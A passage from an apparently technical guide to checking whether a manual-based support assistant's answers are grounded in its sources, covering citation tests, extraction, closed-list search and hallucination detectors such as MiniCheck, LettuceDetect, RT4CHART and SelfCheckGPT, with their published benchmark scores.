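1. It normalises the sentence, the quotation and the passage in the same way. It makes spaces, dashes and quotation marks uniform, rejoins words split across lines, and rewrites both "five seconds" and "5 sec" as "5 s". It leaves commands untouched, because a capital letter or a space can change what they do.
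2. It confirms that the retriever supplied the cited passage.
3. It confirms that the quotation occurs in that passage as one unbroken string and has a minimum length, say five words.
4. It picks out every number with its unit, part number, fault code, button name and command in the sentence, and looks for each one in the cited passage. Only whole matches count, so "5 s" doesn't match part of "15 s".
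5. It flags the sentence if any test fails and reports the missing item.

Suppose the model writes two faulty drafts, both citing passage 1 and both quoting "hold RESET for five seconds".

| Draft sentence | Quotation in passage 1? | Items in passage 1? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To clear F12, hold RESET for fifteen seconds. | Yes | F12 and RESET yes, 15 s no | Flagged |
| To clear F12, hold START for five seconds. | Yes | F12, START and 5 s yes | Passed |

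The first draft shows why the quotation test isn't enough, since an answer can include a genuine quotation and still contradict it. The second draft passes because passage 1 mentions START in its last sentence. The check establishes that each item occurs in the passage, but not that the items belong together. It would also pass an answer that gives a torque value for the wrong bolt or drops the word "not" from an instruction.

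A developer could require every item to occur in the quotation. That would catch the START error, but it would also reject the accurate sentence "To clear F12, hold RESET for five seconds", because the manual's wording is "To clear it" and the fault code is in the sentence before. A plain comparison would also reject a correct unit conversion, such as 3 bar in the reply where the manual has 300 kPa. If software misread a digit when it indexed a table, the check compares the answer with the misread digit.

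The same check can sometimes catch a wrong version. If the assistant has to name the firmware in its instructions, the software flags "On firmware 3.1, hold RESET for five seconds" because "3.1" doesn't appear in passage 1. But it would also flag correct instructions from any passage that doesn't include its version number, so version labels are a more reliable way to catch this error.

### Evidence in a fixed format

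*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) applies the same idea to questions about industrial machines. The system is similar to a manual-based assistant, but its evidence is sensor and maintenance records and a graph of known failure types. The model must return a structured record with four fields: a direct answer, the reasoning, the provenance (which identifies the machine episode and measurements used) and a confidence level. A rule-based verifier confirms that all four fields are present and that the episode and measurements exist in the database. It also checks the source file and row number when the model gives them. Another component flags failures and sends problem cases to a person.

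The researchers compared this requirement with a version that gave the model the same evidence but let it write freely. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

| Measure | Free text | Fixed format with verifier | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid format | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| Valid evidence references | 62% | 83% | 89% |
| Explanation sentences that the evidence supports | 56% | 63% | 72% |

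The full system adds a statistical model that estimates how maintenance would change the risk of failure. The last row comes from an automatic test that estimates whether each sentence follows from the evidence. The requirement improved the references far more than the explanations. With Claude Sonnet 4, the share of supported sentences rose only from 58 to 61%.

A valid reference can fail to support a conclusion. One of the published example answers explains a rotor or bearing vibration fault by citing three voltage statistics. A reference check would accept all three because they exist in the record, but the system's own description of the fault links it to the vibration sensor.

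When Shyalika and colleagues removed the provenance requirement from the full system, a combined reliability score fell from 0.89 to 0.19. Much of that fall was inevitable, because the score includes the format and reference tests and the altered system wrote free text. The drop in supported explanation sentences, from 72% to 42%, is more informative. Ten experts also compared answers to 22 questions and found severe overclaims in 2% of the full system's answers, against 28% of those from a language model alone. The full system had better evidence as well as a stricter format, so the difference can't be attributed to the format alone.

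*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (2026) describes a similar design that companies already use in maintenance-management software. The design repeatedly applies rules to suppress conclusions that the evidence doesn't support.

### Copying the answer from the manual

Aircraft maintenance has produced some of the strictest designs, because technicians must work from approved documents. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, still let their assistant for the 961-page Cessna 172 manual write free text. It finds five pages, and GPT-4.1 writes a reply from them. On 400 test questions, the replies averaged 87.2% similarity in meaning to the reference answers, but a wrong torque value would barely lower this kind of score.

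*SEBRAG* (Signé, Belkacem and colleagues, 2025) has the model select its answer from the retrieved passages instead of writing one. The software numbers every word in the passages, and the model returns only a document name and the positions of the answer's first and last words. The software then copies that stretch. For example, if a user asks what a certain light aircraft is for, the model should return positions 149 to 153, which hold the words "sporting, recreation and tourist flying".

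The copied words always come from the document, but the model can pick the wrong positions. The researchers first gave two 70-billion-parameter models the exact text to find. With the words numbered, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 selected the text exactly in 76% of cases, and the ordinary Llama 3.3 did so in 59%. Without the numbers, the rates were 6% and 3%.

They then tested both models on 100 questions about a recreational aircraft's maintenance manual. Gemini 1.5 Pro drafted the questions, and the researchers checked them by hand. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

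| Model and method | Word overlap with the reference answer | Consistency with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, free text | 0.477 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.3, extraction | 0.377 | 0.939 |
| DeepSeek version, free text | 0.313 | 0.794 |
| DeepSeek version, extraction | 0.365 | 0.931 |

Extraction made both models more consistent with the manual, but it made Llama's answers worse. That is a poor result, because the reference answers were passages from the manual, which should have favoured extraction. The DeepSeek version's gain in overlap is small enough to be due to chance. ModernBERT, a much smaller model trained only to select answers from text, scored 0.375 for overlap and 0.871 for consistency, so a developer who wants extraction may not need a 70-billion-parameter model.

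With this method, the model has to select text even when the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, so the technician gets genuine manual text that doesn't answer the question. Signé and colleagues conclude that the method needs a separate test for missing answers. The selected text can also start too late. In the pump controller's 3.1 manual, "hold RESET" is accurate but dangerous without the preceding step, which isolates the motor.

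### Choosing from a closed list

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (Jo, 2026) describes a search tool for aircraft maintenance, repair and overhaul (MRO) whose language model receives no procedure text. Regulations require technicians to read the certified manual itself, so even a perfect paraphrase couldn't replace it. A search first selects 50 tasks by comparing the question with their titles and chapter headings. The language model receives those titles, headings and task numbers and returns only a new order, such as "3, 15, 7, 1". If its output isn't a valid list, the software keeps the original order. The technician previews the top tasks and opens the chosen one in the official viewer.

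The model cannot invent a step in this design, but it can still find the wrong task. Jo tested the design with 49,643 machine-written queries about 8,229 tasks in Boeing 737 manuals, many with deliberate typing errors. With Llama 3.3 70B, the right task was among the first five results in 91.6% of cases and first in 79.2%. Without the language model, the figures were 85.3% and 60.7%. A model with only 4 billion parameters did almost as well for the first five (91.0%) but put the right task first less often (72.6%). An assistant that displayed only the top result would therefore show a real procedure for the wrong task in at least a fifth of these cases.

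Ten licensed technicians then carried out 197 searches in English and Korean. The right task was among the first ten results in 90.9% of the searches, and a search took 18 seconds on average. The experienced technicians estimated that their usual method takes more than six minutes. That comparison favors the new system because it sets measured times against estimates from memory. It also favors the system because the participants had been given the official task title to rephrase, so they knew what they were looking for, which a technician with an unfamiliar fault may not.

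Searching only titles causes some failures. Jo chose titles because they change less often than the procedures, but two tasks can have nearly identical titles and different steps. Workplace shorthand was also a problem, as when one technician typed "l2 ceiling pnl remove" and didn't find "Aft Entry Ceiling Panel Removal".

A closed list can also control just one part of an answer. In *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG* (Ha and Islam, 2026), a model describes an aircraft-engine procedure in its own words, but the list of tools comes from a fixed table. Software searches the model's answer for the name of a manual section or task and returns the tools recorded for it. The tools were right for six of eight test questions. In the other two, the software matched a single task when the user needed the whole section, so it left out some tools. Ha and Islam attribute these errors to the model's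 free-form answers, which didn't name the section and task consistently. For one question, the model had received only part of the procedure, but the table still supplied the tools for the entire task.

### What strictness costs

Answers that stick strictly to the documents' wording explain less. In the *SEBRAG* test, the reference answer to a question about cleaning a fuel strainer is just "with compressed air". That may be enough for a technician who knows the job, but someone who asks why F12 keeps coming back needs an explanation of the possible causes. Extraction can supply one only if the manual has it in a single place.

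Answers that combine documents are harder still. The pump controller's 3.1 manual links F12 to loss of inlet flow in a table at the back and gives the procedure elsewhere, under "Loss of inlet flow". A complete answer needs both, but *SEBRAG* returns a single stretch of text. Signé and colleagues suggest letting the model extract several. People can also combine the documents in advance, as Ha and Islam did for their tool table. The engine manual doesn't give the sizes of bolts and screws, so they looked them up in a separate parts catalogue and worked out the tools from those. Somebody has to repeat that work when either document changes.

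Stricter rules also leave more questions without an answer. Under Khan and Bhuyan's citation prompt, Qwen2.5 7B refused 17 to 37% of the questions, depending on the dataset. It also broke the citation format in 9 to 30% of the answers it gave, most often in long answers, since one bad sentence disqualified the whole answer. If a filter blocked every malformed answer, 48 to 76% of the questions would get a reply. Some of the refusals were surely right, because the passages were chosen by a simple keyword search, which can miss relevant text. A larger model would probably follow the format better. The study didn't test the model without the citation rule, so its results don't show how many refusals the rule caused.

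A developer can avoid some of these drawbacks by applying strict rules to steps, warnings and values, and looser rules to explanations, where they are usually enough. For F12, software could insert the whole 3.1 procedure, starting with the isolation step. The model would write only the sentence that connects the fault code with loss of inlet flow, citing the table at the back of the manual.

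## How a finished answer is checked against its sources

Unless software copies the whole answer from the manual, the model writes some sentences itself, and any of them can depart from the source passages. The scorer in a grounding check may be a one-line formula, a small trained model or a full language model, but the other steps are much the same.

### From an answer to a verdict

Suppose the assistant has retrieved the 2.x passage about F12 and a second passage about cleaning the inlet filter. It replies: "F12 means the pump has lost inlet flow. Hold RESET for fifteen seconds to clear it. The pump then stays in standby until you press START." A typical check goes through five steps:

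1. Split the reply into claims. The second sentence contains two: holding RESET clears the fault, and the hold lasts fifteen seconds.
2. Make each claim readable on its own. "Hold RESET to clear it" becomes "Holding RESET clears fault F12."
3. Find the best evidence for each claim among the passages.
4. Score how well that evidence supports the claim, for example from 0 to 1.
5. Combine the claim scores into one result for the answer.

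Splitting an answer into separate facts can greatly increase the number of checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small claim-checking model called MiniCheck, cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contained 26 to 41 facts. Comparing every fact with five documents took 130 to 205 checks per biography. In the paper's own tests, sentences usually split into two to four facts, and splitting them raised time and cost by about the same factor. Accuracy hardly changed, with GPT-4 gaining 0.3 percentage points and the best MiniCheck model losing 1.4. Checking whole sentences is therefore often good enough, though splitting is still useful when someone needs to know which part of a sentence is wrong.

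The second step didn't improve accuracy in the same tests either, even though GPT-4 changed 11 to 57% of the sentences, depending on the dataset. A checker can often infer what "it" refers to when the document is about the same subject, but this is riskier when two firmware versions have nearly identical procedures. The rewriting also has to keep conditions from earlier sentences. If an answer reads "On firmware 3.1, isolate the motor. Then hold RESET," and the second sentence becomes just "Hold RESET," the passage for either version will support it.

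In the third step, most checks keep only the passage that gives the claim its highest score. This rule fails when a claim needs facts from two passages, since neither supports it alone. It also hides disagreements between passages. If the prompt contained both the 2.x and the 3.1 procedure, the claim about standby would get a high score from the first, and the check would ignore the contradiction in the second.

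Omissions escape the whole procedure. If a reply based on the 3.1 manual leaves out the isolation step, there is no claim to score.

### Averages can hide a wrong value

Here are invented scores for the five claims in the reply:

| Claim | Score from the F12 passage | Score from the filter passage | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F12 indicates loss of inlet flow. | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Holding RESET clears F12. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
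| The hold lasts fifteen seconds. | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The pump stays in standby after the reset. | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| The standby lasts until the operator presses START. | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The average of the best scores is 0.78, and the lowest is 0.04. With a cut-off of 0.7, the answer passes if the check uses the average and is blocked if it uses the lowest score. Raising the cut-off to 0.8 would catch this error when using the average, but it would also block an answer whose five claims all score 0.79 because the model paraphrased loosely. The average becomes less useful as answers get longer. Fifteen more well-supported claims would raise it above 0.9, even though the reset time would still be wrong. Averages are better for comparing the overall quality of two assistants than for deciding whether a technician should see a particular answer.

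Taking the lowest score has a cost too, because a single false alarm flags the whole answer. If the scorer wrongly rejects a share *f* of supported claims, and its errors are independent, the chance of flagging a faithful answer with *n* claims is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the check wrongly flags 2% of supported claims (*f* = 2%), it flags about 10% of faithful answers with five claims and 33% of those with twenty. Errors within one answer tend to occur together, so the real figures may be lower, but long answers will still be wrongly flagged more often than short ones.

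### Similarity and entailment

The cheapest scorer reuses the embeddings from the search. It takes the embedding *a* of the answer and the embedding *d* of a passage and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *d*) = (*a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …) / (length of *a* × length of *d*).

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) computes a hallucination score by subtracting the highest cosine over all passages from 1. The calculation is almost instant, but it has the same weakness as a retrieval score. An answer that says "Hold RESET for fifteen seconds" can get a low hallucination score when the passage specifies five, because the two are very close in subject.

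*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compensates for this by checking each name, number and noun phrase separately. It adds two measures to the cosine similarity: how much wording the item shares with its evidence, and how well their numbers agree. Number agreement is the count of numbers that occur in both texts divided by the count that occur in either, so "fifteen seconds" against "five seconds" scores 0. The system repeats the comparison after small changes, such as deleting the best piece of evidence or removing punctuation, and gives less credit to a match whose score drops sharply. The riskiest item then determines the answer's score.

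Jia and colleagues use these scores to train a language model that checks answers in deployment. With Llama 2 13B, it reached an AUC of 0.879. AUC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so 0.5 is chance. The number formula could work poorly on manuals, because a correct torque value scores only 0.1 if its evidence is a table with ten different values.

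An entailment (NLI) model is a more direct scorer. It receives two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. A check supplies the passage as the first text and a sentence from the answer as the second. Sinha combines the results like this, where *r*<sub>*j*</sub> is sentence *j* of the answer:

hallucination score = 1 − min<sub>*j*</sub> max<sub>*d*</sub> *P*(*d* entails *r*<sub>*j*</sub>).

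The inner part takes the highest passage score for each sentence, and the outer part takes the lowest of those scores across the answer. In the table, which uses claims instead of whole sentences, the lowest of the rows' highest scores is 0.04, so the result is 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

Unlike cosine similarity, entailment depends on direction. "Hold RESET for five seconds" entails "Hold RESET," but the reverse isn't true. General entailment models are limited because, according to *MiniCheck*, their standard training datasets don't reflect the difficulty of checking model-written text, where one sentence may combine several facts from different parts of a document.

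### Detectors trained for the task

Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a small model to mark unsupported words without first splitting the answer. The model reads the passages, question and answer together and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is hallucinated. Software then joins neighbouring tokens with probabilities above 0.5 into a highlighted stretch. In the F12 reply, the highlight should fall on "fifteen".

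The training data came from RAGTruth, a collection of 18,000 answers in which people marked the hallucinated words. In one case, the source passage describes the third quartile as separating the lowest 75% of the data from the highest 25%. The answer has "highest 75%" instead, and the annotators marked those two words. A wrong value in a repair instruction is the same kind of error.

The larger version of LettuceDetect has 396 million parameters and handles 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. It scored an F1 of 79.2% for detecting whether an answer contained a hallucination. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a detector needs both to be high to score well. On question answering, the task closest to support, its precision was 65.9%, its recall 75.0% and its F1 70.2%. Its F1 for finding the exact hallucinated words was lower, at 58.9% over all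 tasks.

Those scores depend on labels that have since turned out to be incomplete. When other annotators rechecked 408 of the RAGTruth answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. On the relabelled answers, LettuceDetect had a precision of 92% but a recall of only 23% (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *RT4CHART*). Yu and colleagues also relabelled a larger part of RAGTruth themselves, and a quarter of the newly marked hallucinations were numerical or logical errors. In one, an illness had affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". A detector trained on data with such gaps learns to accept some of the errors that matter most in support.

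Developers have since extended LettuceDetect to seven languages and to smaller base models. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds Danish and Icelandic, and *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) adapts the method to Turkish.

A claim checker takes one document and one claim and judges whether the document supports the claim. Much of the accuracy of the best model in *MiniCheck*, which has 770 million parameters, comes from its training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, then put both in a document. Leaving one sentence out produced a nearly identical document that no longer supported the claim. These pairs of documents taught the model to check every fact and to combine information from different sentences.

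On ten datasets of human-labelled claims, MiniCheck, a small model, reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at 2024 prices. MiniCheck's output doesn't include reasons for its verdicts.

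Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained HalluGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters that reasons about a document and a claim, then returns a verdict and a short written justification. Its balanced accuracy over eleven datasets was 75.7%, compared with 77.4% for a newer MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, both scored 84.0%. HalluGuard's training added little there, since the ordinary Qwen3 model it was built from already scored 83.7%. Reasoning made a much larger difference, and switching it off lowered HalluGuard's score by 21.8 points on RAGTruth and 8.1 points overall.

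HalluGuard had a balanced accuracy of 84% on RAGTruth, but only 41% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. It caught 984 of the 1,266 unsupported claims, a recall of 77.7%, and wrongly flagged 1,396 of the 15,045 supported ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.3%. Most of its flags were wrong because supported claims were so much more common. If a developer blocked every answer with at least one flagged claim, the same false-alarm rate would stop about 39% of faithful five-claim answers, assuming independent errors.

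### Asking a language model to judge

An LLM judge needs no special training. The simplest prompt contains the passages, a sentence from the answer and a question such as "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The judge outputs yes or no. A developer can also give it the whole answer and ask for a list of unsupported parts.

RT4CHART, the system by Yu and colleagues, splits this job into smaller ones and links each claim to its evidence:

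1. A language model turns each sentence of the answer into standalone claims. It doesn't see the passages, so they can't influence how it words the claims.
2. Software divides the retrieved text into overlapping sections of 25 sentences. The judge labels every claim as supported, contradicted or absent in each section. One contradiction outweighs any support, and one supporting section outweighs any number of sections without evidence.
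3. The judge considers each claim again with all the retrieved text. If the previous step found support or a contradiction, the prompt points to that section, but the judge has to select the final evidence afresh.
4. Software flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or absent.

The third step handles claims whose evidence is scattered. In the worked example, a company's rules for extending a free trial are spread over three sentences, and no single section contains all of them. The second step finds no support for a correct claim about the extension, but the third step accepts it. Giving contradictions priority in the second step also reveals conflicts between passages that the highest-score rule would hide. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect, the system can flag faithful answers when the retrieved text is repetitive or contradicts itself.

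With the inexpensive GPT-4o mini as judge, RT4CHART had a precision of 84.5%, recall of 71.8% and F1 of 77.6% on the 408 relabelled answers. On the 2,675 answers in the researchers' own relabelled set, precision was 78.1%, recall 92.0% and F1 84.5%. The second result calls for more caution because a language model chose which of the old labels the researchers would review, so errors that language models tend to overlook may have stayed unmarked. However, a spot check of 70 unreviewed cases found very few mistakes.

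Much of RT4CHART's lead over older detectors comes simply from using a language model. GPT-4o mini with a single prompt scored an F1 of 72.7% on the 408 answers, only five points below RT4CHART. RT4CHART's longer procedure helps more with finding the hallucinated words, where it scored 40.4% and the single prompt scored 8.1%. The single prompt may be enough for a system that only has to block bad answers.

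Replacing the judge with GLM-4.7, a stronger open model, changed the kind of errors. GLM-4.7 caught 98 to 99% of the hallucinated answers, but its precision on the larger set fell to 66.3%. RT4CHART also tends to miss changes in certainty. If a manual warns that the pump may restart after a reset and the answer states that it will, the judge may accept the claim because both statements are about restarting.

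### Comparing repeated answers

A model that invents a detail will often invent a different one on the next attempt. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this to detect hallucinations without any documents. The model answers the same request 20 more times with some randomness, and a judge decides whether each new answer supports each sentence of the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average over the 20 samples is the sentence's hallucination score. For example, if the original answer gives a reset time of fifteen seconds, but 18 of the samples give five and only two give fifteen, that sentence scores 0.9.

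The researchers tested the method on 238 biographies that GPT-3 had written from memory. Its scores correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of each biography's accuracy. With only four samples, the correlation was still 0.76, so a developer could save most of the cost.

When Manakul and colleagues gave the judge a reference text instead of the samples, the correlation rose to 0.86. A support assistant already has reference texts in its retrieved passages, so it gains less from repeated sampling. Sampling can also miss an error that the model makes consistently. If the model always misreads a table in the manual the same way, all 20 answers will contain the same wrong value, and the score will be zero. A more recent method, MetaQA, deliberately varies the answer and checks each variation. When Yu and colleagues adapted it to retrieved passages, it too missed most hallucinations.

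### Signals from inside a model

All of these methods work with finished text. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked instead at the calculations inside the model as it writes. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier text to the word being written, and feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training. ReDeEP calculates a score for each:

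- The external context score measures how closely a new word relates to the passages. For each attention head, software takes the 10% of passage tokens to which the head gives the most weight and averages their internal representations. The score is the cosine between that average and the representation of the new word.
- The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. It compares the probabilities of possible next words just before and just after the layer.

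A low first score and a high second score suggest that the model is writing from memory. In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average context score in faithful answers than in hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues found that disturbing the heads that copy text from the prompt worsened predictions on faithful answers more than disturbing other heads did, so the link is probably causal. Such a score could in principle detect that a correct reset time came from training rather than from the manual, which comparing texts cannot do.

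*Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGLens, a detector that uses a richer set of signals taken from a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea. RAGLens records the highest value each feature reaches anywhere in the answer, keeps the features that best separate faithful from hallucinated examples, and adds up their contributions to estimate the risk of hallucination. One useful feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to unsupported numbers and times, such as an age that does not appear in the source.

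On answers by Llama 2 7B in RAGTruth, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.841, against 0.746 for ReDeEP. It can also check text from other models, since the model inside the detector only has to process the answer. But its accuracy depends heavily on the training examples. With Llama 2 7B, a detector trained only on news summaries scored 0.533 on RAGTruth, barely better than chance. A team using it on equipment manuals should therefore expect to label examples from those manuals.

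The most recent of these detectors is designed to analyze answers with a second model, so it works with rented models whose internals are closed. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, run the source, question and answer through a small open model and collect 18 signals, including how strongly each attention head attends to the source. A group of classifiers trained on labelled answers uses these signals to judge whether the answer is hallucinated. One signal is the score from Vectara's hallucination detector, so the method doesn't rely on the small model's internal activity alone.

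Singh and colleagues tested seven reading models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models' best AUCs on RAGTruth ranged only from 0.814 to 0.837, so the smallest model is nearly as useful as the largest. They compare this with 0.733 for ReDeEP, but Xiong and colleagues measured ReDeEP at 0.824 on answers by the larger Llama 2 13B, so some of the lead over ReDeEP may come from the choice of test answers. The best F1 was almost the same as ReDeEP's, at 0.717 against 0.713.

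The method did worse on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of datasets from *MiniCheck*, which Singh and colleagues had kept out of training. Its balanced accuracy was 5.1 to 7.9 points below that of the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model. The researchers attribute the gap to document length, because they had cut training documents to 1,200 characters, while those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000. Five passages from a manual would usually be even longer.

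### Access, delay, cost and explanations

| Method | What it needs | Delay and cost | What it can show a reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Answer and passages | Lowest | The most similar passage |
| Entailment model or MiniCheck | Answer and passages | Low, but rises with the number of claims and passages | The failed claim, without a reason |
| LettuceDetect | Question, answer and passages | Low, one reading per answer | The suspect words, without evidence |
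| HalluGuard | Answer and passages | Medium, because it writes out its reasoning | A written justification |
| RT4CHART | A capable language model | High, many model calls | Each claim with its evidence |
| SelfCheckGPT | The model that wrote the answer | Highest, up to 20 extra answers | Sentences on which the samples disagree |
| ReDeEP | Internals of the model that wrote the answer | Low if the software records them during writing | The suspect words |
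| RAGLens or a second model as reader | An open model and labelled examples | Low, one reading per answer | The signals that raised the score |

A company that rents a closed model can't use ReDeEP, but it can use every other method in the table. Some methods cost many times more than others, but the difference in dollars is often small. At the 2024 price, checking 1,000 answers with MiniCheck would cost about $0.46, assuming each answer has five claims, each claim is compared with five passages, and the passages are about as long as MiniCheck's test documents. RT4CHART costs about $10.40 for 1,000 answers, and both amounts are negligible compared with the cost of a technician's visit.

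Delay is harder to accept, because the user is waiting. For the five-claim F12 reply and 60 sentences of retrieved text, RT4CHART would need about 28 model calls: three to split the sentences, 20 for the separate sections and five for the final labels. Many of these calls can run at the same time, but the three stages must run in order. SelfCheckGPT would need 20 more answers and then 60 judgements to check the reply's three sentences. A method that scores sentences separately can start on the first while the model is still writing the second, which shortens the wait.

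The explanations also differ in how far a reviewer can trust them. A language model writes HalluGuard's justification and may misstate the document. RT4CHART ties its supported and contradicted labels to particular sentences in the passages, and ordinary software can confirm that those sentences exist. An absent label has no sentence attached, so a reviewer who doubts it has to search the passages again.

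## How accurate grounding checks are

The published accuracy of a grounding check depends heavily on where the errors in the test came from. For some tests, models answer questions normally and people mark the hallucinations afterwards. For others, researchers tell a model to write wrong answers, which takes much less work because nobody has to search for the errors. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) call the first kind of error natural and the second synthetic, and they warn that a detector that succeeds on synthetic errors may not succeed on natural ones.

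The hallucinations in *RAGTruth* (2024), the collection used to train LettuceDetect, occurred naturally, while those in *HaluEval* (2023) are mostly synthetic. Li, Cheng and colleagues produced the synthetic ones by giving ChatGPT a question, a background text and the right answer, and telling it to write an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". They collected two such answers per question and had ChatGPT pick the more convincing one. For a question about a politician's party, the right answer is "Conservative" and the hallucinated one is "Labour Party".

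### The same detectors on natural and synthetic errors

Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, ran five kinds of detector on both benchmarks and on TRIVIA+, a natural benchmark they built. TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions from five public datasets, with reference texts of up to 94,000 characters. To find enough errors, the researchers kept questions on which the largest model's answer shared very few words with the known correct answer. About 35% of the answers were unfaithful, but because of this selection, the figure can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate.

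After two rounds of training, the eighteen annotators who labelled TRIVIA+ were still individually right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Two people therefore labelled each sentence in the first third of the data, with two more added if they disagreed and another two if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed the least reliable annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. An answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence in it was unfaithful. Agreement among the annotators was 0.46 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of a detector's apparent mistakes on TRIVIA+ are probably mistakes in the labels.

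The five kinds of detector were:

- SelfCheckGPT, which here compared each answer with three new ones.
- A plain judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decided whether the source supports everything in the answer.
- A few-shot judge, which had the same prompt plus three examples that the judge had previously got wrong.
- An optimised judge, for which Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool rewrote the few-shot prompt.
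- A fine-tuned detector, a Mistral 7B model trained on labelled answers from the same benchmark.

The table gives their F1 scores. The last row follows from the share of unfaithful answers in each test.

| Detector | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ | TRIVIA+, texts over 5,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 | 0.508 |
| Plain judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 | 0.621 |
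| Few-shot judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 | 0.594 |
| Optimised judge | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.670 | 0.535 |
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 | 0.504 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.52 | |

Every detector scored above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the two sets of natural errors. The fine-tuned detector was nearly perfect on HaluEval but scored about a third lower on the other two. SelfCheckGPT did hardly better on RAGTruth than a check that flags everything. The scores for these two detectors are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose their cut-offs using the test answers themselves. The plain judge did not have this advantage but still scored highest on TRIVIA+.

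All the detectors did worse when the reference text was long. F1 was lower on texts over 5,000 characters than on texts under 1,000, by 0.09 for the plain judge and 0.22 for the fine-tuned detector. The researchers had left the longest 16% of the examples out of the fine-tuned detector's training, which may explain part of its drop. ReDeEP, the detector that uses a model's internal signals, couldn't process 14 to 22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the texts were too long. Five thousand characters is about 800 English words. An assistant that retrieves five 200-word passages exceeds that, so the last column is closest to support work.

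### When a model makes the labels

Human labels are expensive, so many teams have a language model label their test answers instead. Chen and colleagues measured how much this distorts the result. On TRIVIA+, the few-shot judge had an F1 of 0.929 when scored against a model's labels, but the same verdicts had an F1 of only 0.692 against human labels.

The labelling model had used the plain judge's prompt, and its labels matched the human labels for 74.9% of the answers, the same as the plain judge's accuracy. The few-shot judge was apparently compared with a version of itself, so the two shared many mistakes, and each shared mistake counted as a correct answer. The fine-tuned detector, a different model, gained much less from the model-made labels, scoring 0.708 with them and 0.663 with the human labels.

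Wrong test labels can also lower a detector's measured score. When the researchers flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the few-shot judge's score fell to 0.613. Errors in the training labels did limited damage, lowering the fine-tuned detector's true score from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of error. A team with a small budget for human labels should therefore spend it on the test answers first.

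### What it costs to catch 95% of errors

A support team can't tell from F1 how many good answers it will lose to stop a given share of the bad ones. Sinha measured this by fixing the share of hallucinations caught and counting the false alarms. The procedure sorts several hundred known hallucinations by score and sets the cut-off so that about 95% of them lie above it. If new hallucinations resemble those examples, the check should catch about 95% of them too, but the procedure doesn't limit how many faithful answers also lie above the cut-off.

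The study's main score averages three others: the embedding similarity and entailment scores from the previous section, and the share of words in the answer that have no close match in the source. Sinha tested it on HaluEval, RAGTruth, and synthetic errors made by swapping answers between questions.

| Check | Test | Hallucinations caught | Faithful answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | Swapped answers | 96% | 0% |
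| Combined score | RAGTruth | 95% | 88% |
| Combined score | HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| OpenAI embeddings alone | HaluEval | 95% | 100% |
| Two entailment models together | HaluEval | 93% | 57% |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | HaluEval | 67% | 7% |

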